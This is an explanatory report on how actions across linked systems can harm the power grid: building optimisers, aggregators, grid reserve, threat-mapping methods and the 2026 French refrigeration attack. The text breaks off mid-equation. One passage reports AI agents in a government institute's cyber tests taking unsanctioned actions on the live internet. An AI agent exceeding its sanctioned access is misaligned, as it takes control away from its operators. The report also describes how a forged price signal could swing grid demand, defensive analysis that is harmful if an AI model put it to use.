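# Harmful chains across connected systems: from building energy control to the power grid

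## What a cross-system chain is, and the systems it passes through

Electricity costs more at some hours than at others, and buildings can shift much of their use earlier or later. A building optimiser is software that schedules a building's heating, cooling, charging or storage to cut cost or energy use, within limits that keep the occupants comfortable. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), a policy document from Britain's energy department (DESNZ), estimates that a home with a heat pump could save more than £250 a year by using it flexibly on a smart tariff.

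One such program makes no difference to anybody outside the building. Thousands of them, acting on the same information, can move the power grid:

1. An electricity supplier publishes the next day's prices, and one hour is much cheaper than the hours around it.
2. The optimiser in an office block reads the prices and moves some heating into that hour. The rooms stay within their temperature limits.
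3. Optimisers in several thousand other buildings read the same prices and make the same move.
4. Demand on the grid climbs by the sum of all those moves, and power stations and batteries have to supply the difference.

On most days this is the intended result, because the cheap hour is usually one with spare power and the grid operator has forecast the rise. But if someone mistyped the price or tampered with it, steps 2 to 4 still follow. The grid then has to absorb a change that nobody planned for, even though no building has broken a limit and no optimiser has exceeded its permissions.

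A cross-system chain is a sequence of actions in two or more linked systems whose combined effect is harmful, although each action is acceptable in the system where it happens. The amount of electricity demand that such chains could involve is growing. DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation on cyber-security rules, puts the flexible demand of British households and businesses at 2.5 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 and the government's target for 2030 at 10 to 12 GW. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of a large power station.

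### Deliberate, accidental and emergent chains

In a deliberate chain, someone arranges the steps. The kind power engineers study most is the load-altering attack, in which a person changes the consumption of many devices to disturb the grid. An accidental chain starts with a mistake, such as a wrong forecast or a faulty software update, which then spreads through systems that treat it as correct. An emergent chain can occur without a culprit or a fault, when each system makes a decision that is sound on its own terms but the decisions together cause harm.

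Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem*, divide sudden swings in demand in a similar way. Attackers may change the settings of many devices; the devices may all respond to a coding error, a misconfiguration or an outside signal; or consumers may act together on a prompt. Lakshminarayana and colleagues knew of no real cyber-attack that had shifted demand on a large scale, which they put at several megawatts. Consumers, however, often shift demand together. When England beat Germany at the Euro 2020 football championship, British demand jumped by about 1 GW at half-time and 1.6 GW after the final whistle. On 5 April 2020 the Indian government asked citizens to switch off their lights to show solidarity during the pandemic, and national demand dropped by 31 GW.

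Both grids coped because the operators knew the swings were coming and had power plants ready to compensate. So the danger of a swing doesn't depend only on its size. The Indian drop was far larger than any swing Britain's flexible devices could produce in 2030, but a much smaller change without warning may be harder to handle.

Evidence for emergent chains is thinner and more theoretical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its components, because it arises from their interaction. Good behaviour by each component therefore does not guarantee a good result overall. In one of the paper's scenarios, a favourable weather forecast prompts a few trading programs in an electricity market to buy. The price edges up, other programs treat the rise as a reason to buy, and the trade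 press reports the trend, which draws in more buyers. This is herding, and the empirical work the paper cites for it covers energy markets during oil-price swings and crises such as Covid-19. That work supports the mechanism, but it does not show building software behaving this way.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described complex systems as those whose overall properties are hard to infer even from full knowledge of the parts and their rules. They argue that extreme harm from AI may come from the way systems interact with each other and with the institutions around them, rather than from a defect in one system. On their account, more connections mean more exposure, and an AI system in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks.

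The three kinds of chain call for different remedies. Ending a deliberate chain means stopping the person behind it, and ending an accidental one means repairing a fault. An emergent chain may require a change to rules that every participant was following correctly. The three kinds also overlap in practice. For example, someone who forges a price signal relies on the same synchronised response that a genuine price would produce.

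A chain may include a break-in, say at the company that publishes the forecast, but the damage occurs several systems later, in places that nobody broke into. In an ordinary break-in, the intruder damages the system they entered without permission, and whoever guards that system can look for them. In this chain, the building optimisers' logs would show valid commands based on data from the usual supplier.

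Nor is a chain the same as a cascade of equipment failures, although it can set one off. Britain had such a cascade on 9 August 2019. According to the trade magazine Network (2020), it began with a lightning strike. The grid's frequency then fell so fast that small generators tripped off, which deepened the shortage, and within 80 seconds of the strike automatic equipment had disconnected 1.1 million customers. Most steps in a cascade like this leave obvious traces, because plant stops working. The line is blurry, though. The small generators shut down because their protective settings told them to, which is closer to an acceptable local action than to a breakdown. Part of the remedy has been to change those settings, in a programme that NESO's *What is frequency?* describes. (NESO is the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's grid.)

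### Who controls what, and who can see it

The building optimiser usually belongs to the building's owner or tenant, though an outside firm may run it. Its data cover the rooms, the meter, the weather forecast and the tariff. Darius and colleagues describe the household version, a home energy management system, which coordinates heating, appliances, solar panels and perhaps a battery to lower bills, preserve comfort and use the home's own solar power. None of this requires data on what the neighbours' systems are about to do or on the condition of the grid.

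The control platform is one level up. It is the online service through which one company sends commands to many devices or sites. A manufacturer may run one for its heat pumps, or a charging company for its chargers. The platform records each device's status and every command, and it can control a lot of power from one place. DESNZ points out that just over 6,000 public chargers of 50 kW each total more than 300 MW. Companies also hire platforms from outside suppliers, so two competing firms could be sending their commands through the same one.

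An aggregator is a company that controls many customers' devices and sells their combined flexibility to the grid or the market. It sells demand response, which is a change in electricity use, made on request or in response to a price, that helps balance the grid. The aggregator can cause this change directly, by sending a command to a car charger, or indirectly, by offering a price and letting the customer's software react. Customers normally keep the right to override the aggregator. An aggregator can monitor its own portfolio closely, but it has no reason to know what a rival has scheduled for the same 15 minutes.

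British ministers plan to treat any company that controls 300 MW or more of such devices as an essential service, because a compromised firm of that size could affect a grid already under strain. The government's central estimate is that 11 companies would qualify in the first year. The planned rules cover whoever creates, alters or times a control signal, but not a firm that publishes tariffs, weather or carbon data without setting how devices respond to it. The company at step 1 of the building example could therefore fall outside the rules.

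The grid operator monitors the widest area in the least detail. NESO is the operator for Britain, and PJM Interconnection is the operator for 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Separate companies run the local distribution networks that reach homes and offices. The grid operator's control room staff watch voltage, frequency and power flows on the high-voltage network and instruct generators and batteries to produce more or less, but they do not control thermostats. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that measuring every customer's demand in real time is impractical, that local networks are poorly monitored, and that utilities lack direct access to data from all the smart devices. When demand jumps, the staff see it almost at once, but the records that explain it may belong to a company the grid operator has no dealings with.

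Data centres are buildings full of computers, owned by technology firms or by landlords who rent out the space. They matter here because they run much of the software in this list and use very large amounts of electricity. The owner controls the computing load, the cooling and, usually, back-up generators. Switching to back-up power during a grid emergency is a planned use of this equipment. In October 2026 a US emergency order prompted PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to do so if necessary, as The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) reports.

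Some disconnections from the grid are unplanned. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, writes that data centres took 3 GW of demand off PJM's grid in seconds during 2026, and expects mandatory "ride-through" rules, which would oblige sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, an opinion piece about a loss of more than 3 GW in Virginia, argues that policy has to address how these sites behave as well as what they cost. If each site was switching to its own supply to protect its computers, this is about the closest example of an emergent chain in the public record, because a precaution that is sensible for one building causes a large disturbance when many take it together.

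US institutions are responding. In November 2026, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, submitted separate proposals on computing loads to federal regulators, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). A month earlier, the regulators had approved a PJM registry of sites that draw 50 MW or more. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* explains that the registry will record each site's location, power supply and schedule for increasing its demand. The operator will then know more about which large sites are on its grid, but the registry won't show what each site is doing in real time.

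The newest of these systems is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. (Engineers also use "agent" for much simpler programs, including heating controllers, but the narrower sense applies here.) If a facilities manager asks an agent to lower the electricity bill, it might read the tariff, look up the forecast and change a temperature setting. Each of these requests to another program is a tool call. The company that deploys the agent chooses its tools, which determine what it can control and what information it receives. Unlike the other systems, an agent has no natural place in the sequence. With enough permissions, it could read from a weather service, write to a building optimiser and message an aggregator within one task.

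Agents sometimes go beyond what their operators sanctioned. In a paper quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two of its cyber-security challenges. The institute knew of no real-world harm. The challenges tested hacking ability, so the results don't show how often an agent that manages heating would take unsanctioned actions.

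### Why supply and demand must match from second to second

Power lines do not store electricity, so generators and batteries have to supply it at the moment customers use it. Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. In Britain the target is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 hertz of the target and aims for 0.2.

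NESO's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* (2026) compares the grid to a car. Rising demand is a hill that slows the car unless the driver accelerates, and falling demand is a downhill stretch. A sudden fault is a bump in the road, which a heavy lorry takes better than a light car. The vehicle's weight corresponds to inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines connected to the grid, which slows changes in frequency. This gives other controls time to restore the balance between supply and demand, and that time is typically a few seconds according to NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from a US national laboratory.

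Wind turbines and solar panels connect to the grid through electronics and do not naturally provide inertia, so disturbances affect a grid that relies on them more quickly. Such a grid can still be safe. NESO says Britain needs less inertia than it once did because batteries now respond almost instantly. NESO also pays for inertia from fifteen large spinning machines that burn no fuel.

Reserve is generation, storage or flexible demand held ready to correct an imbalance. Britain's fastest service responds within half a second. In an example from the energy supplier EDF, the Viking Link, a cable from Denmark, trips while delivering 1.4 GW, and the supply is lost in about a second. Inertia slows the fall in frequency, and other services then replace the missing power over the next two hours. Operators size their reserve around the secured loss, which is the largest sudden imbalance they run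 the grid to withstand within its normal frequency limits. An imbalance affects the grid in the same way whether it comes from a broken cable or from ten thousand heat pumps starting together.

If the imbalance is too big for the reserve and frequency keeps falling, the last defence is automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers. This protects the grid as a whole, but customers in those blocks lose power. At Western Power Distribution, a local network company, the relays must be able to cut at least 60% of the company's demand at the national peak, in nine stages, according to a document on the NESO website. The disconnections in August 2019 affected some essential services, and the official review called for further improvements to the load-shedding scheme, according to a later NESO project report.

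Load shedding can only correct a shortage of power. When demand suddenly drops, as with the data centres, frequency rises, and the operator has to cut generation or find something to absorb the surplus.

### Three questions about any suspected chain

A chain can happen only if there is a working path from the first action to the last. To establish that, someone has to show that the optimisers take their prices from the same source, that they act without a person checking, and that their permissions allow the change. A deliberate chain also requires someone with the access and the motive to start it.

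The severity of the harm would depend on how much demand moved, how quickly, and how much reserve the grid had at the time. The number of connected devices is a poor guide to how much demand would move, because many will be idle, switched off or already doing what the signal asks.

A harmful chain might not be noticed in time because the evidence is split between organizations. The supplier records the price, the platform records the commands, and the grid operator records the frequency. Each record can look normal by itself, and there may be only seconds to compare them.

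## Finding the links between systems

An analyst can find a harmful path more quickly by starting from the harm and working backwards, because any path that doesn't end there can be dropped. Working forwards means picking a command and following everything it might set off. If each step offered ten possible commands, there would be 100,000 possible five-step chains, nearly all of them harmless.

### Working backwards from the harm

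In the building example the harm is a sudden, unplanned change in electricity demand, so the dangerous quantity is megawatts. The mapping then goes like this:

1. State the harm as a quantity, a place and a speed: a change of so many megawatts, on this grid, faster than its reserve can respond. A rough figure is enough to begin with.
2. List everything that can move the quantity. For a property company that means heating, cooling, car chargers, batteries, back-up generators and computer rooms. Equipment that might suddenly switch off belongs on the list too.
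3. For each item, list everyone and everything that can command it, such as the tenant, the building optimiser, the manufacturer's control platform, an aggregator, a maintenance contractor or an AI agent. Include automatic behaviour, for instance what a heat pump does when it loses its internet connection.
4. For each of those, list the information it acts on and who supplies it.
5. Look for names that turn up more than once, and add up the megawatts behind each.
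6. Write down the evidence for every link (a setting, a contract, a log entry, a test) and its date.

Suppose a property company has 300 office buildings, each with 200 kilowatts of heating and cooling that software can shift, or 60 MW in all. Three vendors' optimisers run 100 buildings each, so no vendor seems to control more than 20 MW. But all three optimisers read the same tariff, so the whole 60 MW depends on one source of data. One maintenance contractor can change the settings in 240 of the buildings, so that company's passwords give access to 48 MW. The contractor probably has other customers as well, and the property company's records would not show how many megawatts they add. These megawatt figures are upper limits, since much of the equipment will be idle at any given moment.

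After attacks on refrigeration systems in late 2026, John Harmon of the software company Elastic gave similar advice in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. He told security teams to start by identifying what is connected, who can reach it and what would happen if it failed. His list covers the equipment and those who control it, but not the information they act on. An inventory of devices would therefore miss the tariff in the example, which affects more megawatts than any vendor or contractor does.

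### Four kinds of link

A command link exists where one system can instruct another. In a notice that appears in Global Security Mag's *Recommandations à destination des acteurs du secteur de l'énergie et de l'eau*, ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, describes how activist hackers reached an industrial site's remote management interface over the internet and stopped a wind farm for several hours. The owner lost money, but ANSSI mentions no wider effect. Command links are the easiest to find, because somebody had to set up an account or a permission for each one. The links people forget are rarely used, such as the access a manufacturer keeps for repairs.

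Two systems have a shared data link when they act on data from the same source, even if they have never exchanged a message. For example, two rival optimisers may buy weather forecasts from the same provider. If the forecast wrongly predicts a freezing morning, both will heat their buildings early. A network diagram shows a line from each optimiser to the provider but none between the optimisers, so the analyst has to check their settings and purchase contracts to find the link.

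A shared supplier is a company that makes, hosts or maintains parts of both systems. In November 2026, an attack on Coolworld, a provider of refrigeration equipment, sharply raised temperatures in cold rooms at France's national blood service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). The service caught the attack in time to avoid losing any blood. A problem at a supplier like this could affect all its customers, even though a blood bank is unlikely to think of itself as connected to the others.

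Physically linked systems are connected only by the wires that feed them. For example, one company's car chargers might all start together, causing grid frequency to dip. Another company's batteries would detect the dip and discharge, as they are set to do. The two companies have exchanged no data and may have no supplier in common. To find links like this, the analyst needs to know which substation feeds each site and how the equipment there responds to changes in voltage and frequency. An IT department's records are unlikely to include either fact.

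The classic account of these links is *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), in which Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly described four types of dependency between networks such as power, gas, water and telecommunications. A dependency is physical when one network needs another's material output, as a pipeline needs electricity for its pumps. It is cyber when one network needs information from another, and geographic when a single local event, such as a flood, could hit both. It is logical when the networks are connected in some other way, often through markets or human decisions.

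Their scheme classifies dependencies between whole infrastructures, so it puts commands and shared data in the same category. Defenders of buildings need to treat the two separately, because cancelling a password ends a command link but doesn't stop two optimisers from reading the same price. The scheme also has no category for a shared supplier. The nearest idea in the paper is common-cause failure, where one cause disrupts several networks at the same time, as opposed to cascading failure, where a problem in one network causes the next to fail. The geographic category is useful as an extra check, because two control platforms with different owners may run in the same data centre.

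### Attack graphs and hazard analysis

Security engineers often turn a list of links into a set of paths by drawing an attack graph, a diagram of the routes an intruder could take through a network. Each point on the diagram is a state the intruder could reach, such as control of one program, and each arrow is a step that becomes possible from there.

Safety engineers have a different method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It examines control loops, meaning a controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it gets back. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws the loops. Next, the analyst takes every command in turn and asks whether harm could follow if the controller

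- doesn't give the command,
- gives it,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.

The last job is to work out how each harmful case could arise.

An optimiser's command to heat a building in advance could be harmful if the grid is short of power and thousands of other buildings are heating too. The optimiser might still give the command because it receives a price but no measure of what the other buildings are doing. Unlike an attack graph, STPA can find this missing feedback in a system with no fault and no intruder.

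| | Attack graph | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Network layout, the software on each machine, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities | Losses to prevent, control loops, every command and its feedback |
| What comes out | Ordered routes, a rough probability for each, a ranking of machines to secure | Commands that can be harmful, the circumstances, the causes, and the limits each command needs |
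| What it misses | Harmful use of legitimate commands, accidental and emergent chains, physical links, uncatalogued vulnerabilities | How likely each case is, the technical route an intruder would take, anything outside the loops the analyst drew |

STPA can also miss the danger from building optimisers if the analyst's diagram covers too little. An analyst who draws one optimiser and one building will conclude that an extra hour of heating is harmless, which is true of one building. The diagram must include the grid and the whole fleet of optimisers acting on it to show the danger.

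Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, tested two ways of finding attack paths on a real case, the 2015 cyber-attack that cut power to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine. One came from Lockheed Martin, a US defence company. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software agents improve by trial and error for a reward, to search for sequences of exploits that achieve a set aim. The other, from Aalto University in Finland, is an attack graph with a probability on each arrow. The probability that an intruder can take over a given program is

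p = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

where each e is the published ease-of-exploitation score of one vulnerability in that program, divided by the highest possible score. If a program has two vulnerabilities with values of 0.5 and 0.4, p is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The team multiplied the probability of reaching each program by the damage possible there, added up the results along the routes, and then repeated the sum with each device made perfectly secure in turn.

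Securing one interface computer near the intruders' entry point reduced the final impact most. Securing the database server, which had the highest initial damage score, made no difference, and nor did securing an engineering workstation with 170 of the network's 423 known vulnerabilities. Neither machine lay on a route to the attackers' goal, so a defender who went by vulnerability counts would have secured the wrong machine first. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the team changed the scoring system.

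The formula's rankings are more believable than its percentages, because it treats ease-of-exploitation scores as probabilities, which they aren't, and multiplies the terms as if the vulnerabilities were independent. As a result, any program with a long list of vulnerabilities comes out as almost certain to be compromised.

Herttuainen and colleagues go further and claim that the two methods validate each other because both found the same attack routes as the incident record, but it is hard to agree. The utility never published its network layout, so the team rebuilt one from assumptions. They also required the learning agents to use techniques already associated with the group blamed for the attack. Lockheed Martin staff were testing their own product. The two best sequences, with success probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44, each have three steps on a single device, while the incident record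 has eight stages. The vulnerability in the top sequence has a catalogue number from 2016, the year after the attack.

The record also describes how the intruders took over the operators' screens and told circuit breakers to open. A graph of vulnerabilities leaves out that command because operators give it as part of their job. An analyst using STPA would have started with the command and asked when it could do harm. The two methods therefore work best with STPA first, to identify the dangerous commands, and an attack graph second, to show who could reach them.

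### The French supermarket attack

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, intruders changed the refrigeration settings in hundreds of French shops. Freezers routinely defrost by briefly warming their coils to prevent ice from building up (Exame, 2026). The intruders prolonged the defrosting and raised the temperature settings until food spoiled. At least 15 fires broke out. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that a manager in Normandy, whose monitoring team had warned him of odd temperatures that morning, thought the problem was confined to his own shop.

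The shops belonged to competing supermarket chains, including Intermarché, Carrefour, Coopérative U, E. Leclerc and Monoprix. The link between them was their refrigeration controllers, which connect to the internet so that contractors can check temperatures remotely. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received updates. E. Leclerc first said that the attack had hit one of its equipment suppliers, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). According to later accounts, the intruders reached the shops' own controllers. If so, the supermarket chains shared a product rather than a live service, and that kind of link remains even after a customer stops dealing with the supplier.

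Besides Danfoss controllers, ANSSI lists compromised controllers under the names Copeland and Dixell in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération*. These are two brands of one product line, but an analyst who mapped suppliers by brand name would have counted them separately.

The reported number of affected shops changed as more reports came in. Intermarché told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack had affected 150 of its stores, but on 12 October the AFP news agency reported at least 300 for the same group, including its Netto shops. Coopérative U's figure fell from over 100 to 80. Carrefour reported 80 and Monoprix about 30. With 300 for Intermarché and Netto and 80 for Coopérative U, the four figures add up to 490. On 13 October the finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the attack had hit about 700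 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. E. Leclerc, which gave no number, and independent shops probably make up much of the difference.

A French government report of 9 November also gives a figure of 700, but for commercial sites of all kinds. These included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The best figure is therefore about 700 sites, most of them supermarkets. Not all of them lost food, because some shops stopped the warming in time.

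Losses varied even more. The Normandy manager threw away €3,000 of products, while two shops in eastern France lost €270,000 between them. Intermarché put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Other estimates put losses that high only for the whole country, so the total is still uncertain.

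The November report blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) lists the evidence: the hackers' digital infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet, and traces of Farsi. Paris prosecutors have opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leader and two deputies, and are seeking international arrest warrants. Iran had not responded when the news broke, and it routinely denies such operations. Language traces are easy to fake, so the match with infrastructure from earlier attacks is probably stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it. The report doesn't cover the second wave of attacks in early November, which reached at least 11 countries according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). It is unclear whether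 the same people carried out both waves.

Nobody has shown that the supermarket attack affected the power grid. Where shops defrost with electric heaters, the intruders must have changed electricity demand as well as temperatures, but no report mentions a disturbance. The same hackers did interfere with industrial controllers at several small hydroelectric plants. The official report calls the effects "moderate" and doesn't give the number of plants, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran*. The National's *Trail of Iran’s fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (2026) reports that Shahid Kaveh also shut down a small British energy site in July. The energy department said the wider system was never at risk.

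There is no evidence that the attack used AI either. Arab 48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026) reported on 19 October that none had emerged, and coverage of the November findings adds none. One security consultant thought moderately skilled hackers, even teenagers, could have carried it out.

The case is closer to an ordinary break-in than to the building example, because the damage happened inside the equipment the intruders had entered. It is still good evidence that a shared supplier can affect many sites, and that a normal function can be dangerous when it runs too long in hundreds of places at once.

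### How a map goes wrong

A map often stops at the company's boundary. When it does, a line ends in a word like "vendor" or "cloud", with no company name and no figure for the megawatts beyond it. Another sign is a fault that looks local until competitors report the same thing, as the manager in Normandy discovered. The property company can ask its contractor how much equipment the contractor controls across all its customers, and what would happen if every site received the same command. If the contractor won't answer, the map should mark that total as unknown instead of leaving it blank, because a reader may take a blank for zero.

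Checking only one brand of equipment is a similar mistake. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* reports that British businesses felt safe in October because they mostly used another manufacturer's controllers. Later that month, researchers found a serious flaw in those too, and retailers worked evenings and weekends to get thousands of devices off the open internet. The manufacturer disputes the comparison with the French attack. Still, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre gave safer advice when it recommended reviewing all remotely accessible refrigeration equipment, whoever made it.

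If every line on a map stands for data and no substation appears, nobody has looked for physical links. In operation, the sign of an omitted physical link is that equipment changes its output when no log contains a command. The batteries in the earlier example would do this, and so would a data centre that switched to its own supply after a dip in voltage. An analyst who sees several sites react at the same moment should compare their electrical connections before searching for an intruder.

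Data routes can be just as hard to see if they bypass the office network. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a Polish heat and power plant that involved a private mobile network, a route investigators had not seen attackers use before. The investigation took more than three months. Traffic or a command with no matching line on the map suggests a missing link, and a list of the site's SIM cards and modems may explain it.

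Finally, maps go out of date. By 5 November, less than four weeks after the French attack, the number of controllers from the affected product lines visible on the internet had fallen by 53%, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys. Any list of exposed devices from early October was therefore about half wrong. Connections missing from the map are more dangerous than outdated entries. A contractor adds a modem, an optimiser's new version reads a different forecast, or an old controller drops out of the maintenance records but stays online. A map is out of date if logs contain accounts or devices that it lacks, or if devices on it no longer respond. Analysts can check it by tracing a few dozen commands from last week's logs back to whoever gave them and the data behind them. If they can't trace a command, that part of the map needs correcting.

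## How building optimisers turn a shared signal into a shared change in demand

Walls, floors and water tanks hold heat for a few hours, so a building optimiser has some choice about when to run the heating. It needs forecasts of the weather, the number of people in the building and the price of electricity to choose well. ACEEE, a US energy-efficiency research group, describes commercial platforms that learn when people use a building, adjust individual rooms and respond to signals from the grid. Many run as software on top of the existing building management system.

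### The calculation inside an optimiser

The software divides the coming day into periods and chooses how much power to use in each. In a simple version, with one heat pump and one indoor temperature, it has to

minimise Σₜ pₜ xₜ Δ

while obeying three rules in every period t:

0 ≤ xₜ ≤ X

Lₜ ≤ θₜ ≤ Uₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (Δ / C) × [η xₜ + gₜ − (θₜ − oₜ) / R]

The symbols mean:

- Σₜ: the sum over all periods, each of which lasts Δ hours
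- pₜ: the forecast price, in pence per kWh
- xₜ: the electric power the heat pump draws, in kW, which is what the software decides
- X: the most power the heat pump can draw
- θₜ: the indoor temperature, with Lₜ and Uₜ as the lowest and highest acceptable values
- oₜ: the forecast outdoor temperature
- gₜ: the forecast heat from people, sunshine and machines, in kW
- η: the units of heat the pump delivers per unit of electricity
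- R: the building's resistance to heat loss, in °C per kW
- C: the energy needed to warm the building by 1°C, in kWh

The optimiser minimises the electricity bill while keeping within the limits on equipment and comfort. It must also account for the physics of the room, which gains heat from the heat pump and occupants and loses it through the walls.

The price appears only in the bill, so a wrong price can change which permitted schedule looks cheapest but cannot make the optimiser break a comfort or equipment limit. Weather and occupancy enter through the rules, so a mistake in either changes how much heat the building seems to need.

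Many optimisers repeat the calculation every period with the latest forecasts and carry out only the first step of each new schedule, a method called model predictive control. If someone corrects a bad forecast at noon, the optimiser adjusts the afternoon's schedule, but the building has already used the morning's electricity.

Controllers that use reinforcement learning work differently. They usually practise in a simulated building first and receive a score after each action, for example

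score = −pₜ xₜ Δ − λ dₜ

where dₜ is the number of degrees by which the room missed its comfort range, and λ sets how many pence a degree of discomfort is worth. After many trials the software has a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each combination of time, temperature and price. Comfort is now a penalty, and the controller may accept the penalty when electricity is expensive enough, unless the designer adds a fixed limit outside the learned part. A learned policy also has no list of constraints for an assessor to read. The only way to find out how it responds to an odd price is to give it one in a test.

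### Ten thousand buildings and one false price

Suppose a building needs 100 kWh over four hours and can draw at most 50 kW. The fixed total replaces the temperature rules in this example. The cheapest schedule is to draw the full 50 kW in the two lowest-priced hours.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Bill at true prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price (pence per kWh) | 30 | 28 | 20 | 26 | |
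| Energy used with a correct forecast (kWh) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | £23 |
| False forecast (pence per kWh) | 15 | 28 | 20 | 26 | |
| Energy used with the false forecast (kWh) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | £25 |

With the false forecast, the optimiser calculates a bill of £17.50. The supplier charges the true price, so the owner pays £25, which is £2 more than necessary.

Ten thousand such buildings add 500 MW of demand in hour 1 and remove 500 MW in hour 4. This is well above the 300 MW threshold in the planned British rules, though whether it matters depends on the grid and its reserve. Every optimiser found the right answer for the data it received. Together the owners lose £20,000, but each loses only £2 and so has little reason to investigate.

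A larger forecast error does not necessarily cause a larger swing in demand. Hour 1 replaces hour 4 once hour 1's forecast price falls below 26 pence, so a false price of 25 pence would move as much power as one of 15 pence. If the forecast were 10 pence too low for all four hours, the total error would be larger, but no power would move because the same two hours would still be cheapest.

The owner's loss is also a poor guide. It equals 50 kWh times the difference between the true prices in hours 1 and 4. If the true price in hour 1 had been 26.4 pence, each owner would have lost 20 pence, but the 500 MW would still have moved.

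For a real group of 10,000 buildings of this size, 500 MW is an upper limit, because some will already be warm and others will have to heat in hour 4 whatever it costs.

### Three causes of the same swing

A false price is only one way to add 500 MW of demand in hour 1. When the price is false, the fault is in the data, and the optimisers and the control platform work properly.

An intruder with a stolen password, or an employee acting without authority, could also command all 10,000 heat pumps through the company's own control platform. The price data would be correct, so a defender who checked only the price feed would find nothing wrong. Comfort and equipment limits stored in each building's own controller would still apply, but the same person might be able to change limits stored on the platform.

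In honest herding, many optimisers respond to the same true price and nobody has done anything wrong. In the example, all 10,000 buildings respond to the correct forecast by staying off in hour 2 and running at full power in hour 3, so demand rises by 500 MW at the start of hour 3 on an ordinary day. Researchers have studied honest herding more than the other two causes because it needs no attacker.

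### When many devices follow one price

Total demand from many households is normally smooth, because one family's kettle goes on as another's goes off. If households act independently, the relative fluctuation in their total demand is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of households, so 10,000 households have a hundredth of the relative fluctuation of one.

Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated what happens when the households share a price signal. Each simulated home had a battery and a simple controller, which bought electricity whenever the price fell below an acceptable level. That level rose as the battery emptied. The homes had different patterns of use, but they all received the same price, and their purchases no longer averaged out. Total demand was often either close to zero or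 close to its maximum, which was roughly

N × (charging power + average household demand)

With 2 kW of charging power and average demand of 0.5 kW, the maximum is 2.5 kW per household, or five times the average. Without the batteries, total demand in the simulation stayed below twice the average.

The highest peaks tended to follow a long expensive spell, when every battery was empty and the price dropped slightly, so they did not always fall in the cheapest hours. Power could still be scarce at that point, and demand response would then worsen the shortage it is meant to relieve.

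Han and colleagues gave every home the same battery and the same rule, which makes synchronisation more likely than it would be in a real town. They also used a random price series that was unaffected by how much the homes bought. Hirth (2026) argues in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* that this second simplification has misled most research on electric cars.

Hirth, a German energy economist, reviewed 44 studies of how electric cars that charge in response to prices affect local grids. Nearly all of the 38 simulations produced a new peak in the cheap hours, and in most of them peak demand doubled. The other six studies used field experiments or meter data, and five of them also found new peaks. In one of the five, Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta, Canada. A small reward for charging off-peak more than doubled the number of times that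 groups of ten cars would have exceeded the capacity of a hypothetical shared transformer. When the researchers managed the charging centrally instead, the number halved. The exception was a trial in Utrecht, where Brinkel and colleagues optimised public charging against market prices but capped it in the cheapest periods. Local transformers were congested for 21% less time.

Of the 38 simulations, 34 treated the price as fixed. In a real market, a rush into the cheapest hour raises the price of that hour, and some of the cars would then do better to charge at another time. Hirth modelled this with the equation

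p = aR³ + ε

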